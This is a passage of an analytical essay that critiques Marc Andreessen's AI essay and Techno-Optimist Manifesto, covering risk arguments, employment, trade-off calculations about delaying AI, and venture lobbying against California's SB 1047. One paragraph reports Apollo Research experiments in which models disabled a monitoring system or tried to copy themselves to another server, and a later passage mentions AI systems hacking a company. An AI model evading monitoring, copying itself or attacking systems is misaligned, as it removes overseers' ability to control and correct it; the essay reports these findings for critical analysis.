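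Andreessen begins with the benefits he expects from AI. Every child will have an infinitely patient tutor that offers "the machine version of infinite love", and every scientist, artist, doctor and head of government will have a similar assistant. Productivity, wages and scientific discovery will surge, and wars will kill fewer people because commanders will get better advice. These vivid promises give readers something to lose if politicians slow AI down.

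Andreessen also argues that intelligence improves nearly everything. He says that clever people do better in work, health and raising children, and that people have used their intelligence to raise living standards about ten-thousandfold in 4,000 years. That figure can't be a measure of income, because if a farmer then lived on the equivalent of a dollar a day, the average person would now have to receive $3.65 million a year. Knowledge did make people richer, though not by that much, but intelligence also helped them build chemical weapons and nuclear bombs. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who published an annotated copy of the essay, complains that Andreessen lists only the successes. Jacobs adds that countries at war often want to kill a lot of people, and that AI could help them do it.

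### Does past panic show present safety?

Andreessen then explains people's fear of AI by saying that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic, a "social contagion" that convinces people the technology will destroy the world or society. His evidence is the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old alarms about new inventions. A moral panic in his sense is close to an availability cascade. The people he describes as making dramatic statements, inflaming the panic and using it to demand new laws are availability entrepreneurs, though he uses neither term.

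He allows that a panic may form around a legitimate concern. But his history cannot show that this concern is empty. If every important technology causes a panic, then the dangerous ones do so as well as the safe ones, and a panic gives no clue as to which kind AI is:

P(dangerous | panic) = P(dangerous), if P(panic | dangerous) = P(panic | safe)

A better argument would be that electric light, cars and radio did not destroy society, so perhaps AI won't either. But a run of good outcomes doesn't show that the risks were negligible. If each of twenty major technologies had carried a 5% chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through all twenty unharmed would still have been 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The record also couldn't include a technology that caused human extinction, because nobody would have survived to record it.

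The archive is also one-sided. Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted that a technology would do harm and, if so, where they appear in the collection. Public health experts, for example, warned against leaded petrol in the 1920s, and governments eventually banned it because lead was poisoning people. A collection of warnings that now look silly shows that people sometimes fear new things without reason, but it cannot show how often they do.

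### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen divides the people who want AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe that only new laws can prevent disaster, and "Bootleggers", who stand to profit from those laws. His Bootleggers are chiefly the heads of AI companies, who might like government protection from start-ups and from open-source AI, which anyone may copy and modify.

The terms come from *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), an article Bruce Yandle wrote while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. In the 1970s he had reviewed proposed regulations for a federal council on wages and prices, and he found that companies were occasionally afraid of losing costly rules, because rules can keep competitors out. His example was the law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for it, and bootleggers support it because it shuts down their legal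 competitors. Regulators like it too, because it is easy to administer. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called the idea "perhaps novel but crude".

Andreessen moves the story to national Prohibition in the 1920s, which doesn't weaken it, but he also changes the ending. Yandle wrote that both groups gain, whereas in Andreessen's version the bootleggers win and the Baptists are left wondering what went wrong. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformers presented as a cure for banks that were "too big to fail". He observes that the same banks are now much larger. But banks can grow for many reasons, so their growth after the law doesn't show that the law caused it.

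Andreessen also widens the category of bootlegger. Yandle's bootleggers profit from a rule's effect on the market, but Andreessen includes people who receive a salary or grant to "foster AI panic", and says that professional AI safety experts are "paid to be doomers". A researcher who earns the same salary whether or not a law passes is not a bootlegger in Yandle's sense. She may still be biased, since donors might lose interest if researchers found nothing to worry about, but Andreessen would need to show that the bias had distorted her findings. Jacobs followed one of the links Andreessen gave as evidence of people "paid to attack AI" and found a Stanford project whose researchers reported many benefits as well as some causes for concern.

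The charge fits Andreessen at least as well as it fits many of his opponents. He ends the essay by saying that he and his firm are thrilled to back as many AI engineers as they can. Regulation would impose costs on the companies he invests in, so he stands to profit if there is none. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper from George Washington University, applies Yandle's theory to deregulation too and concludes that the pattern is universal. On that view, accelerationists who sincerely want to fill the universe with intelligence could be the Baptists of deregulation, and technology investors could be its bootleggers.

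Jacobs objects that Andreessen questions everyone's motives except his own. A critic in Disconnect, an online technology publication, writes that a16z was one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency and suggests that Andreessen needed AI as a new story after the crypto boom collapsed.

Some facts count in Andreessen's favour. He did not hide that he invests in AI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, he said he avoids naming specific companies because his firm is a registered investment adviser, which may explain why he gave readers no list of its holdings. He also asked the government to give AI start-ups no assistance, which a purely selfish investor in start-ups would be unlikely to request. A financial interest also doesn't make a claim false. Andreessen accepts this, since after sorting his opponents by motive he promises to consider their arguments on the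 merits.

### Can a machine without desires be dangerous?

Andreessen first considers the fear that AI will kill everyone. He calls this a category error, a mistake about what kind of thing AI is. He argues that AI, unlike animals, did not evolve to compete for survival. In his view, it is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, so it has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

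This argument has some merit. Films have encouraged people to imagine machines with an animal's urge to dominate, and anyone who predicts such an urge should explain where it would come from. But the danger does not depend on whether a machine is alive or feels desire. A chess program can beat you without any feelings about winning. Similarly, a system that a company has trained to get results might get them by harmful means, and the harm would be the same even if the system had no inner life. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply on the blog of another venture capital firm, criticizes Andreessen's sentence about AI having no goals for containing an exceptional number of questionable assumptions.

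Andreessen's description of AI's benefits makes his position harder to defend. He calls the AI tutor patient, compassionate and loving, but treats the same technology as only code when he discusses its dangers. Jacobs calls this a bait and switch. Andreessen could reasonably reply that "compassionate" describes how the tutor behaves and implies nothing about feelings, but then a system could also behave in a hostile way without having feelings. He also predicts that AI will be "the control layer for everything in the world", which weakens his comparison of AI to a toaster.

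Later experiments count against his claim that AI has no goals, if a goal means an aim that shapes behaviour. In December 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported on experiments in which it told models to pursue an aim and then let them find evidence that their developers would thwart it. Some models sometimes disabled a monitoring system or tried to copy themselves to another server. This shows that a program can resist control without being alive, but not that AI will act against its developers unprompted, because the researchers had supplied the aim and staged the situation. Jacobs had already questioned the phrase "controlled by people" in 2023, pointing out that chatbots were inventing court decisions although nobody had designed them to.

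Andreessen also objects that the fear is unscientific because nobody says what would disprove it. That is a fair challenge to anyone who claims that catastrophe is certain, but people who say only that it is possible can test particular steps toward it, as Apollo did. Andreessen offers no test for his own prediction that AI will never develop motives, though it needs one just as much.

Most of his reply is about the people who are worried. He suggests that AI researchers who express alarm are claiming credit for the importance of their work, as he thinks Robert Oppenheimer did over the atomic bomb. He calls AI risk a cult, mentions the Peoples Temple and the Manson Family, and quotes Wikipedia's description of millenarianism, the belief that a total transformation of society is coming, with phrases about AI inserted. He also says that worried people demand military strikes on data centres,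 and links to an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Jacobs considers about as extreme as AI's critics get.

This is the clearest use of shame in the essay, and it puts the same pressure on worried engineers as the insult "decel". Andreessen tells readers to treat the statements of paid safety researchers "appropriately", which in context means discounting them. That would be sensible if the statements carried no information, like the planted ones in the worked example. Andreessen doesn't show that they carry none, and readers who take his advice would also ignore any real evidence the researchers have.

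### Speech, jobs and inequality

Andreessen next addresses the fear that AI will damage society by producing hate speech and false information. He says that on social media, limited restrictions led governments and activists to demand ever more censorship. He accepts that some speech must be illegal but thinks broad censorship inevitably follows. He also asks whose values an AI system should follow, which is a good question because a few companies or officials could abuse the power to decide. But he never says whether AI-made falsehoods would do serious harm, which was the fear he set out to answer. Jacobs replies with an old maxim that the abuse of a thing is no argument against its proper use, and adds that otherwise we could have no laws.

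Andreessen also wrongly describes "AI alignment" as a recent term used by people worried about offensive or misleading output. Researchers worried about extinction had been using it for years to mean getting a very capable system to pursue what people intend. By confusing the two groups, he makes a technical field look like a campaign for censorship.

Andreessen's argument about jobs is stronger. He argues that machines make goods cheaper, customers spend the savings on other things, and new industries hire the workers who lost their jobs. Economists use the term "lump of labour fallacy" for the belief that there is only a fixed amount of work. Andreessen recalls that people predicted mass unemployment from outsourcing in the 2000s and from automation in the 2010s, and says that by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever.

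He then considers the case in which machines replace all existing human labour, and predicts still more jobs and higher wages. The argument fails in this case. Suppose a machine rents for $2 an hour and completes ten tasks an hour, so each task costs 20 cents. No employer will pay more than 20 cents an hour to a person who completes one task an hour. New industries don't help if machines can do the new work equally cheaply. Many goods would become cheaper too, but land would not, so the worker might be unable to pay the rent. People could still earn good wages where customers prefer a human or where machines are scarce, but pointing out the lump of labour fallacy doesn't establish whether they would earn enough to live on.

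In *Argument analysis of Andreessen’s ‘AI Will Save the World’ article*, the futurist Ross Dawson also expects strong employment but warns that the disruption to people's lives could be brutal. Mass unemployment had not arrived by October 2026, which fits Andreessen's forecast. But overall employment figures can hide heavy losses in particular occupations, and three years is a short time in which to test his claim that technology "never will" destroy jobs.

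On inequality, he argues that the owners of a technology make the most money by selling it to everyone. His example is Elon Musk's Tesla, which began with an expensive sports car, moved on to cheaper models, and made Musk the richest man in the world. This is persuasive as an argument about access. Andreessen noted in 2023 that anyone could use leading chatbots for free, and free chatbots remain common. He also links to a summary of research in which the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value they created.

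But a product can reach everyone while most of the profits go to a few people, as Musk's example shows. Dawson points out that workers' share of American income has fallen below its level at any time before 2008. Given how much value Andreessen expects AI to create, Dawson thinks it would be extraordinary if the companies that own the most popular systems did not take a very large share.

### Misuse, China and the plan

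Andreessen agrees with the fifth fear, that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He rejects a ban because AI is mathematics and code, which are everywhere, so stopping it would take a world government that monitored every computer. His argument is strong for models that anyone can already download, but much weaker for the most capable new systems, because training one takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. A government could set rules for the few companies that can afford this, and would not need to monitor every computer to do so.

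Andreessen would rely on existing criminal law, and says that every proposed misuse of AI he knows of is already illegal. That claim is harder to defend since Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, which made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. The act does fit his fallback position that governments should ban new misuses as they appear. But waiting for the first case makes more sense for fake photographs than for engineered diseases.

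He also wants people to use AI for defence, for example against computer attacks and epidemics. He recommends systems that let people prove who they are, to counter fake people and videos. He links to an article about Worldcoin, an identity project in which a16z had invested.

Andreessen ends with the fear he calls "probably the scariest". He says that China sees AI purely as a means of controlling its population and intends to spread that system abroad, and he calls Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all. After arguing against panic for thousands of words, he raises an alarm himself, with a named enemy and familiar examples such as TikTok and 5G phone networks. The worry has some basis, because the Chinese state does use AI for surveillance, but developing AI faster than China would not make an American system any easier to control.

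The argument also conflicts with what he said about misuse. If AI is "like air" and will be everywhere, it is hard to see how one country could keep it from another. Andreessen wants no regulatory barriers to open-source AI, which Chinese companies can download as easily as anyone else. Chinese companies have since released strong open models, including DeepSeek's R1, which drew worldwide attention in January 2025. R1's release supports his prediction that open AI would spread, but it fits less well with his picture of Chinese AI as centralised control, because people can run a downloaded model on their own machines.

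His plan has five parts:

- Large AI companies should build as fast and aggressively as they can, but the government should not protect them from competition.
- Start-ups should have the same freedom, with no government assistance.
- Open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers at all.
- Governments should work with companies to use AI for defence, and against problems such as disease, malnutrition and climate change.
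- Western governments, companies and scientists should together seek global dominance in AI, including inside China.

The plan would not require companies to test their systems before releasing them. Jacobs suspects that Andreessen welcomes government as a customer and objects to it only as a regulator.

Guzman's *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’* (2023) covered the essay for Fortune on the day it appeared. The same month, Andreessen discussed it with his partner Martin Casado on a16z's podcast, in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), which the firm released again in January 2026. Neither the press coverage nor the podcast shows that anyone came to agree with him. Point Nine's reply shows that the essay did not persuade everyone in Andreessen's own industry, even among people who admired him for helping to invent the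 web browser.

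## The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on his firm's website on 16 October 2023, four months after his essay on AI. In that essay he listed five fears and tried to answer each. The manifesto covers technology in general and consists mostly of short declarations, many beginning "We believe". It is about 5,200 words long and has 15 parts, with titles such as "Lies", "Truth" and "The Enemy". TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto* likens its line breaks to a poem's.

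"The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" opens with "We are being lied to" and a list of things "we are told", for example that technology takes our jobs and ruins the environment. Andreessen doesn't name the liars. He then says he is "here to bring the good news", and "good news" is the literal meaning of "gospel".

### Growth, markets and intelligence

Andreessen reasons that an economy can grow by adding people, using more natural resources or improving its technology. He argues that rich countries are losing population and resources have limits, so only technology can keep growth going for ever. Most economists would agree that technology drives living standards in the long run. But Andreessen also believes that "everything good is downstream of growth", and that a society without it falls into infighting, collapse and finally death. Japan has grown very slowly since the early 1990s without collapsing.

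Andreessen takes his case for markets largely from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices carry knowledge no central planner could gather. He also turns Nordhaus's 2% estimate into a claim that innovation is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". That ratio compares what makers gain with what everyone else gains, and it leaves out the harm a product may do. He also claims that comparative advantage guarantees high employment at any level of technology. Comparative advantage means that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. It doesn't limit how far wages can fall, so it doesn't help a worker who has to compete with a $2-an-hour machine.

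Borrowing from Nick Land, Andreessen calls technology and markets together the "techno-capital machine". He says he believes in accelerationism, which he says will ensure that the "Law of Accelerating Returns" comes true. This is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's claim that technological advances speed up later ones. As with the physics of e/acc, if this were a real law, it would hold without a movement to enforce it.

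The machine runs on intelligence and energy, and Andreessen wants to "drive them both to infinity". He calls AI a "universal problem solver". He proposes raising everyone's energy use to the level "we" have and then multiplying that by a thousand. Americans use about 9 kilowatts each, counting industry and transport. A thousand times that for 8.2 billion people is about 74,000 terawatts, more than half of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Nearly all of it would end up as heat, even if it came from clean power stations, and the planet would warm by tens of degrees. Andreessen doesn't mention this problem, which people could reduce by using some of the energy in space.

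### Why a creed is easy to repeat

Current Affairs' *‘Techno-Optimism’ is Not Something You Should Believe In* (2023) describes the text as closer to a religious catechism than a manifesto. Pixel Envy's *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* complains of absolutist framing meant to shut out disagreement and fact-checking. Both critics are hostile, but they have a point. A reasoned essay gives grounds for each claim, so a reader can accept some and reject others. The manifesto's "We believe" only reports what a group thinks, so evidence against the belief, such as a calculation about waste heat, doesn't contradict the statement.

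A creed is easier to repeat than an argument because people need to remember only one line instead of a series of steps. Most lines in the manifesto are short enough to post on Twitter and make sense alone. Anyone who repeats a line with "we" in it also speaks as a member of the group. Near the end, Andreessen invites readers to become allies and assures them that "The water is warm." In a note accompanying the podcast episode *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, his firm, a16z, said it hoped listeners would "join us in this Techno-Optimist movement". Andreessen had already written about starting cascades, and he now offered the public a name, a set of slogans and a group to join.

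Fortune (2023) compared Andreessen with Sam Altman, who was expressing similar opinions at about the same time. Andreessen wrote that a universal basic income would turn people into "zoo animals", while Altman said only that such payments were "not enough". Altman's comments caused far less outcry. The comparison is rough because the two men had different reputations, but it suggests that Andreessen's wording won him attention, much of it unfriendly, that his opinions alone would not have.

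### Enemies and saints

Andreessen says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He claims that society has suffered a "mass demoralization campaign" for six decades, and lists twelve names under which it has operated. "Existential risk" comes first. "Precautionary Principle", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management" appear together further down, and most of the others concern the environment or the social duties of business. Andreessen later writes a separate sentence beginning "Our enemy is" for only one of these five terms, the precautionary principle, which he calls "deeply immoral".

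These names cover very different activities. Trust and safety teams remove fraud, threats and images of child abuse from online services. That work has little in common with advocating for the economy to shrink, but Andreessen puts both in the same campaign, much as accelerationists group different opponents under the word "decel".

Andreessen doesn't keep to his distinction between ideas and people. He attacks "know-it-all" experts and says that elites have a fashionable wish for "more suffering and death". He writes that people who hold the wrong ideas suffer from *ressentiment*, a bitter envy, and need help to escape their "self-imposed labyrinth of pain". A reader who admits to worrying about AI can therefore expect other techno-optimists to treat the worry as a symptom of *ressentiment*. This is the kind of social pressure that drives a reputational cascade.

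In place of notes, Andreessen lists 56 "patron saints" and promises that if you read their work, "you too will become a Techno-Optimist". The list starts with the Twitter accounts of Beff Jezos, bayeslord and the Pessimists Archive. It also includes Adam Smith, the computing pioneer Ada Lovelace, and John Galt, a character in a novel by Ayn Rand. Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian Futurist who later helped write the first Fascist programme, is on the list too. Andreessen paraphrases Marinetti's 1909 manifesto without naming it, and says technology must be a "violent assault on the forces of the unknown". He also praises liberal democracy, so the borrowing is better evidence that he likes Marinetti's manifesto than that he sympathises with Fascism.

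Two of Andreessen's patron saints, Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, are awkward choices because they took existential risk seriously, and Andreessen lists that term first among the names of the demoralisation campaign. In 1955 Russell and Albert Einstein warned that hydrogen bombs might put an end to the human race. Von Neumann published an essay called *Can We Survive Technology?* the same year.

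### "A form of murder"

Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He adds that if someone stops an AI system from existing, the deaths it could have prevented are "a form of murder".

When a drug arrives a year late, it comes too late for everyone who dies of the disease in that year, and most of their families never learn that a cure was close. If Sunstein is right that people barely notice missed benefits, they will give these deaths too little weight. The manifesto's word "murder" makes the deaths easier to notice by implying that someone is to blame. But murder requires an intent to kill. If failing to hasten a cure were enough, an investor who put money into cryptocurrency instead of medicine would be guilty too.

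Andreessen also makes the precautionary principle's mistake in reverse. He counts the deaths from delay and overlooks any deaths from haste.

An illustrative calculation shows how much this matters. About 62 million people die each year, out of some 8.2 billion. Suppose that AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths. A one-year delay then costs about 6.2 million lives. Suppose also that researchers use the year to make AI safer. Counting only people now alive, the delay saves more lives than it costs if it cuts the chance of everyone dying by more than this:

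6.2 million / 8.2 billion = 0.00076, or about 0.08 percentage points

That is roughly one chance in 1,300. The threshold rises with the share of deaths that AI would prevent:

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost to a one-year delay | Cut in extinction risk that would justify the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.62 million | 0.008 percentage points |
| 10% | 6.2 million | 0.08 percentage points |
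| 50% | 31 million | 0.38 percentage points |
| 100% | 62 million | 0.76 percentage points |

If a year's delay for safety work would lower the risk from 5% to 4.9%, it is worthwhile in the first two rows but not in the last two. Counting future generations would lower every threshold. Unless AI could also reverse ageing, counting years of life would lower them too, because most people who die in a given year are old.

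Andreessen's argument therefore works only if a delay would reduce the risk very little. That could be true because AI poses no such danger, because a year of research would achieve nothing, or because a delay would let a less careful developer take the lead. He argues for none of these in the manifesto, though in the June essay he had argued that believing in the danger was a category error.

### Formal models of the trade-off

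Nick Bostrom, whose paper on vulnerable worlds had alarmed bayeslord, makes the most developed case for speed. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Everyone now alive will die without some great medical advance, so when Bostrom considers only their interests, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

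If a typical person has 40 years left, and superintelligence that goes well would extend this to 1,400, then a 3% chance of success is worth 42 years on average. Launching superintelligence would therefore raise life expectancy even at a 97% risk of death. Bostrom does not call such a risk acceptable, and his more complicated models allow for each extra year being worth less than the last.

The calculation also compares launching now only with never launching, although developers could launch later. In the bottom row of the table, AI would end death altogether. Suppose that in this case the risk of catastrophe is 20% today and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of waiting cuts the risk by 2 percentage points, well above the threshold of 0.76, and waiting stays worthwhile for about ten years. If research removes only a fiftieth of the remaining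 risk each year, the first year of waiting cuts it by 0.4 points, and developers should launch at once.

In Bostrom's models, the best course is often to get close to superintelligence quickly and then pause before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Such a pause is a deceleration of AI and therefore wrong under Andreessen's rule. In an introductory note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on his numbers and says that the best overall timing depends on other important factors. The mathematician Olle Häggström still classes the paper as accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Another weakness of the comparison with surgery is that a patient accepts the risk for herself, whereas whoever launches a superintelligence does so for everyone, including children, who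 have the most years to lose.

Waiting can be dangerous too, because people may misuse or lose control of the systems they already have. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes this danger in a simple rule. A month's delay is worth taking when

m × A > w

Here m is the monthly growth rate of safety knowledge, A is the future danger that this knowledge would reduce, and w is the danger of spending another month with existing systems. With illustrative values of 5% for m, 10% for A and 0.2% for w, the benefit of a month's delay is 0.5%, which exceeds w, so the delay is worthwhile. If m is only 1%, the benefit falls to 0.1% and the delay does more harm than good, and if nobody learns anything during the delay, it only adds risk.

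*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading developer and a follower six months behind. If both observe a pause, extending it from 24 to 36 months cuts the remaining risk of catastrophe by about two-thirds in the baseline case. If the leader pauses alone, the follower overtakes it after about a year. That timing largely reflects the model's assumptions, but the result supports a reasonable argument against slowing down alone. That argument is much narrower than Andreessen's, because it leaves room for a pause that everyone observes.

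### How people received it

The line about murder spread quickly, often through people who disliked it. Current Affairs and 404 Media quoted it, and TechSpot put it in a headline. 404 Media also noted that Andreessen echoed e/acc's language about decels. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, disputed Andreessen's claim that techno-optimism is a material philosophy, not a political one. Meyer's argument is stronger, since Andreessen names socialism and "statism" among his enemies.

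Support is harder to measure. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) said that Andreessen often says aloud what other technologists and investors think. If so, the manifesto may have made a common private opinion easier to express. Altman's similar comments suggest that the opinion was already common at the top of the industry. Axios also reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, listened to Andreessen and would host him as a star guest at his AI forum the following week. Andreessen had this access before he published the manifesto, so it is not evidence of the manifesto's influence.

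According to a wiki article, *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen blocked the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on Twitter after Patel, who had interviewed him earlier that year, published counterarguments to the manifesto. In the manifesto, Andreessen had quoted the physicist Richard Feynman's dislike of "answers that can't be questioned". One block is a small matter, but interviewers and founders who depend on access to investors may take note of it.

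On 1 January 2026 the firm reissued a conversation about the manifesto between its two founders, Horowitz and Andreessen (2026). This shows that the firm is still promoting the manifesto, but a cascade would require other people to repeat its message. There is good evidence that journalists and technologists noticed the manifesto, but very little that it changed anyone's mind.

### What Andreessen has said since

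The June essay's argument that AI is only mathematics was still under discussion in November 2024, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, criticised it at a conference in San Francisco (Hays, 2024, *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen’s argument*).

By 2026 Andreessen was putting more emphasis on obstacles. In a podcast that his firm summarised in *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (a16z, 2026), he argued that change will come more slowly than either utopians or doomers expect, because a world of 8 billion people is messy. In June he spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, in a conversation published as *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026; "p(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). He said that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional, such as regulation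 and a lack of infrastructure.

These remarks weaken the argument about lives. If hospitals and regulators take years to adopt new tools, a one-year delay in a system's arrival may cause few additional deaths at first, and the top row of the table could be more accurate than the second. Andreessen could reply that slow institutions should be reformed too, but then the number of deaths would depend on those reforms as well as on how soon laboratories build more capable AI.

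On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, his two reasons were early signs of self-improving AI and an incident in which OpenAI's systems hacked the company Hugging Face. Altman and Musk agreed that a slower pace was necessary.

Huang and Isaac collected objections from other technology leaders in their New York Times article *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told the laboratories to stop pretending that their motives were purely altruistic. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called the laboratories a cartel. Andreessen made the same charge of bootlegging in his June essay, though the critics may have reached it without him. Huang and Isaac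 don't quote Andreessen, and none of the critics they quote argues that a slowdown would cause deaths.

Amodei comes closer to that argument than they do. He writes that his father died of a disease that researchers cured a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He accepts that delay harms people but still wants to slow down, because he thinks the risks have grown. He published a second essay on the subject later in the year, and that December Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei always feels obliged to begin with AI's great potential.

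## Venture-funded lobbying against California's SB 1047

Andreessen used his essays to try to change people's minds about AI, and on 14 December 2023, two months after the manifesto, his partner Ben Horowitz announced that their firm would also try to influence who held office. In *Politics and the Future*, Horowitz (2023) called the partners "non-partisan, one issue voters" and said they would support candidates who wanted an "optimistic technology-enabled future" and oppose any who wanted to "choke off important technologies". He thought governments should make AI obey the law without "regulating math, FLOPs, methods of R&D". FLOPs, or floating-point operations, are the arithmetic steps developers count to measure how much computing they use to train a model.

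At first, most of the firm's political money went to cryptocurrency causes. In *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, Karpf (2024) put the firm's gifts to political action committees at nearly $50 million by July 2024, most of it to Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a California congresswoman who lost in the US Senate primary. Other Californian politicians could see from this what technology investors might do to a candidate they disliked, although the attack had nothing to do with AI safety.

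Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) explained their politics more fully in *The Little Tech Agenda*, published on 5 July. "Little Tech" is their name for start-ups. They argue that a dominant company stops relying on better products and lobbies for laws that new rivals cannot afford to obey, which leads to a monopoly or cartel and eventually a stagnant economy. This is Yandle's story about bootleggers, with start-ups as the victims. As evidence, they cite the slower growth of American productivity since the 1970s, which economists also explain in many other ways. They also object to a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, which would fall on wealthy investors.

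They don't mention SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that their firm was campaigning against at the time. The bill is a useful test of their argument because large companies that expected it to protect them should have welcomed it. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that no Big Tech company had publicly supported it. Google opposed it unless legislators amended it, IBM opposed it outright, and every major AI developer was lobbying against it or belonged to a trade group that was. Later exceptions were Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI and endorsed the bill in August, and Anthropic, which told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A law that large companies dislike can still hurt small companies more, but only if it applies to small companies.

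### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the state Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the statement on extinction, co-sponsored the bill, and Bengio and Hinton endorsed it.

In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) one of these, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

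Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan and publish a redacted copy. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or something comparably grave. It prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers also had to hire an outside auditor every year, report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours, and let employees report dangers without punishment.

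The Attorney General could sue a developer that broke these rules. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, that meant $10 million or $30 million.

Wiener made large concessions as the bill advanced. In April it set no minimum training cost for the models it covered, and it included models trained with less computing power if developers could expect them to perform as well as the largest. He added the $100 million floor in response to worries about start-ups. The most important later changes came on 15 August.

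| Subject | July 2024 | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" to prevent it |
| False statements to the state | Perjury, a crime | Civil penalties |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | A nine-member board within an existing agency |
| Penalties for carelessness | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or when public safety is in imminent danger |
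| Fine-tuned models | Covered above 3 × 10²⁵ operations | Covered only if fine-tuning also cost over $10 million |

Anthropic requested the change to penalties. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which is broadly sympathetic to the bill, describes the change as the most significant amendment, one that greatly weakened the protection the law would give.

### Could developers go to prison?

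By early April, the California Chamber of Commerce was complaining of "potential criminal liability," as CalChamber (2024) reported after a committee hearing. At the time, the bill required developers to certify their models' safety under penalty of perjury, and the chamber thought nobody could be certain enough to sign.

In June the start-up investor Y Combinator, led by the e/acc supporter Garry Tan, made this much easier to picture by writing to legislators that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), a political newsletter, reported the argument on 21 June, and Geek News Central reprinted the passage two days later in *Little Tech brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). Andreessen Horowitz made a milder claim, that the bill would impose "in some cases criminal liability".

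Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called the claim about jail a scare tactic. Perjury means stating something under oath while knowing it is false. An executive who certifies that her company's model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon has not committed perjury if she believed it, even if a terrorist later proves her wrong. She may have committed it if her engineers had already shown her that the model could help. Brookings agrees with Wiener on the law and adds that prosecutors rarely charge perjury, though it mentions a fear that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the power.

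Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied to Wiener in a 14-page letter on 2 August. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct. But he pointed out that executives would have to swear to estimates of vague risks, and predicted that their lawyers would tell them to list every imaginable danger, which would make the certificates useless. This objection is reasonable, but it doesn't support what Y Combinator had told legislators and founders.

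Wiener removed perjury from the bill two weeks later. On 13 August, shortly before he did, Pirate Wires (2024) still listed criminal penalties among the critics' main complaints. The bill did create a criminal penalty for lying, but people repeated the false claim that a developer could be jailed for an honest mistake. A founder in a prison cell is the kind of image that Kuran and Sunstein expect an availability entrepreneur to use.

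### Would it end open-source AI?

The California Chamber of Commerce had also raised this objection in April. A company cannot switch off copies of a model that others have downloaded, so requiring it to be able to shut the model down would seem to make open release illegal. Opponents called this requirement a "kill switch". Wiener answered that he had never meant it to cover copies outside a developer's control, and said a June amendment had made that "crystal clear".

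The amended bill still did not limit the duty to models the developer controlled. It applied that limit to "derivatives", a term that included exact copies, but not to "a covered model", which it also listed. Andreessen Horowitz, which had read this part of the bill more carefully than Wiener, its author, pointed out the gap in its August letter. Wiener then added the missing words, which improved the bill.

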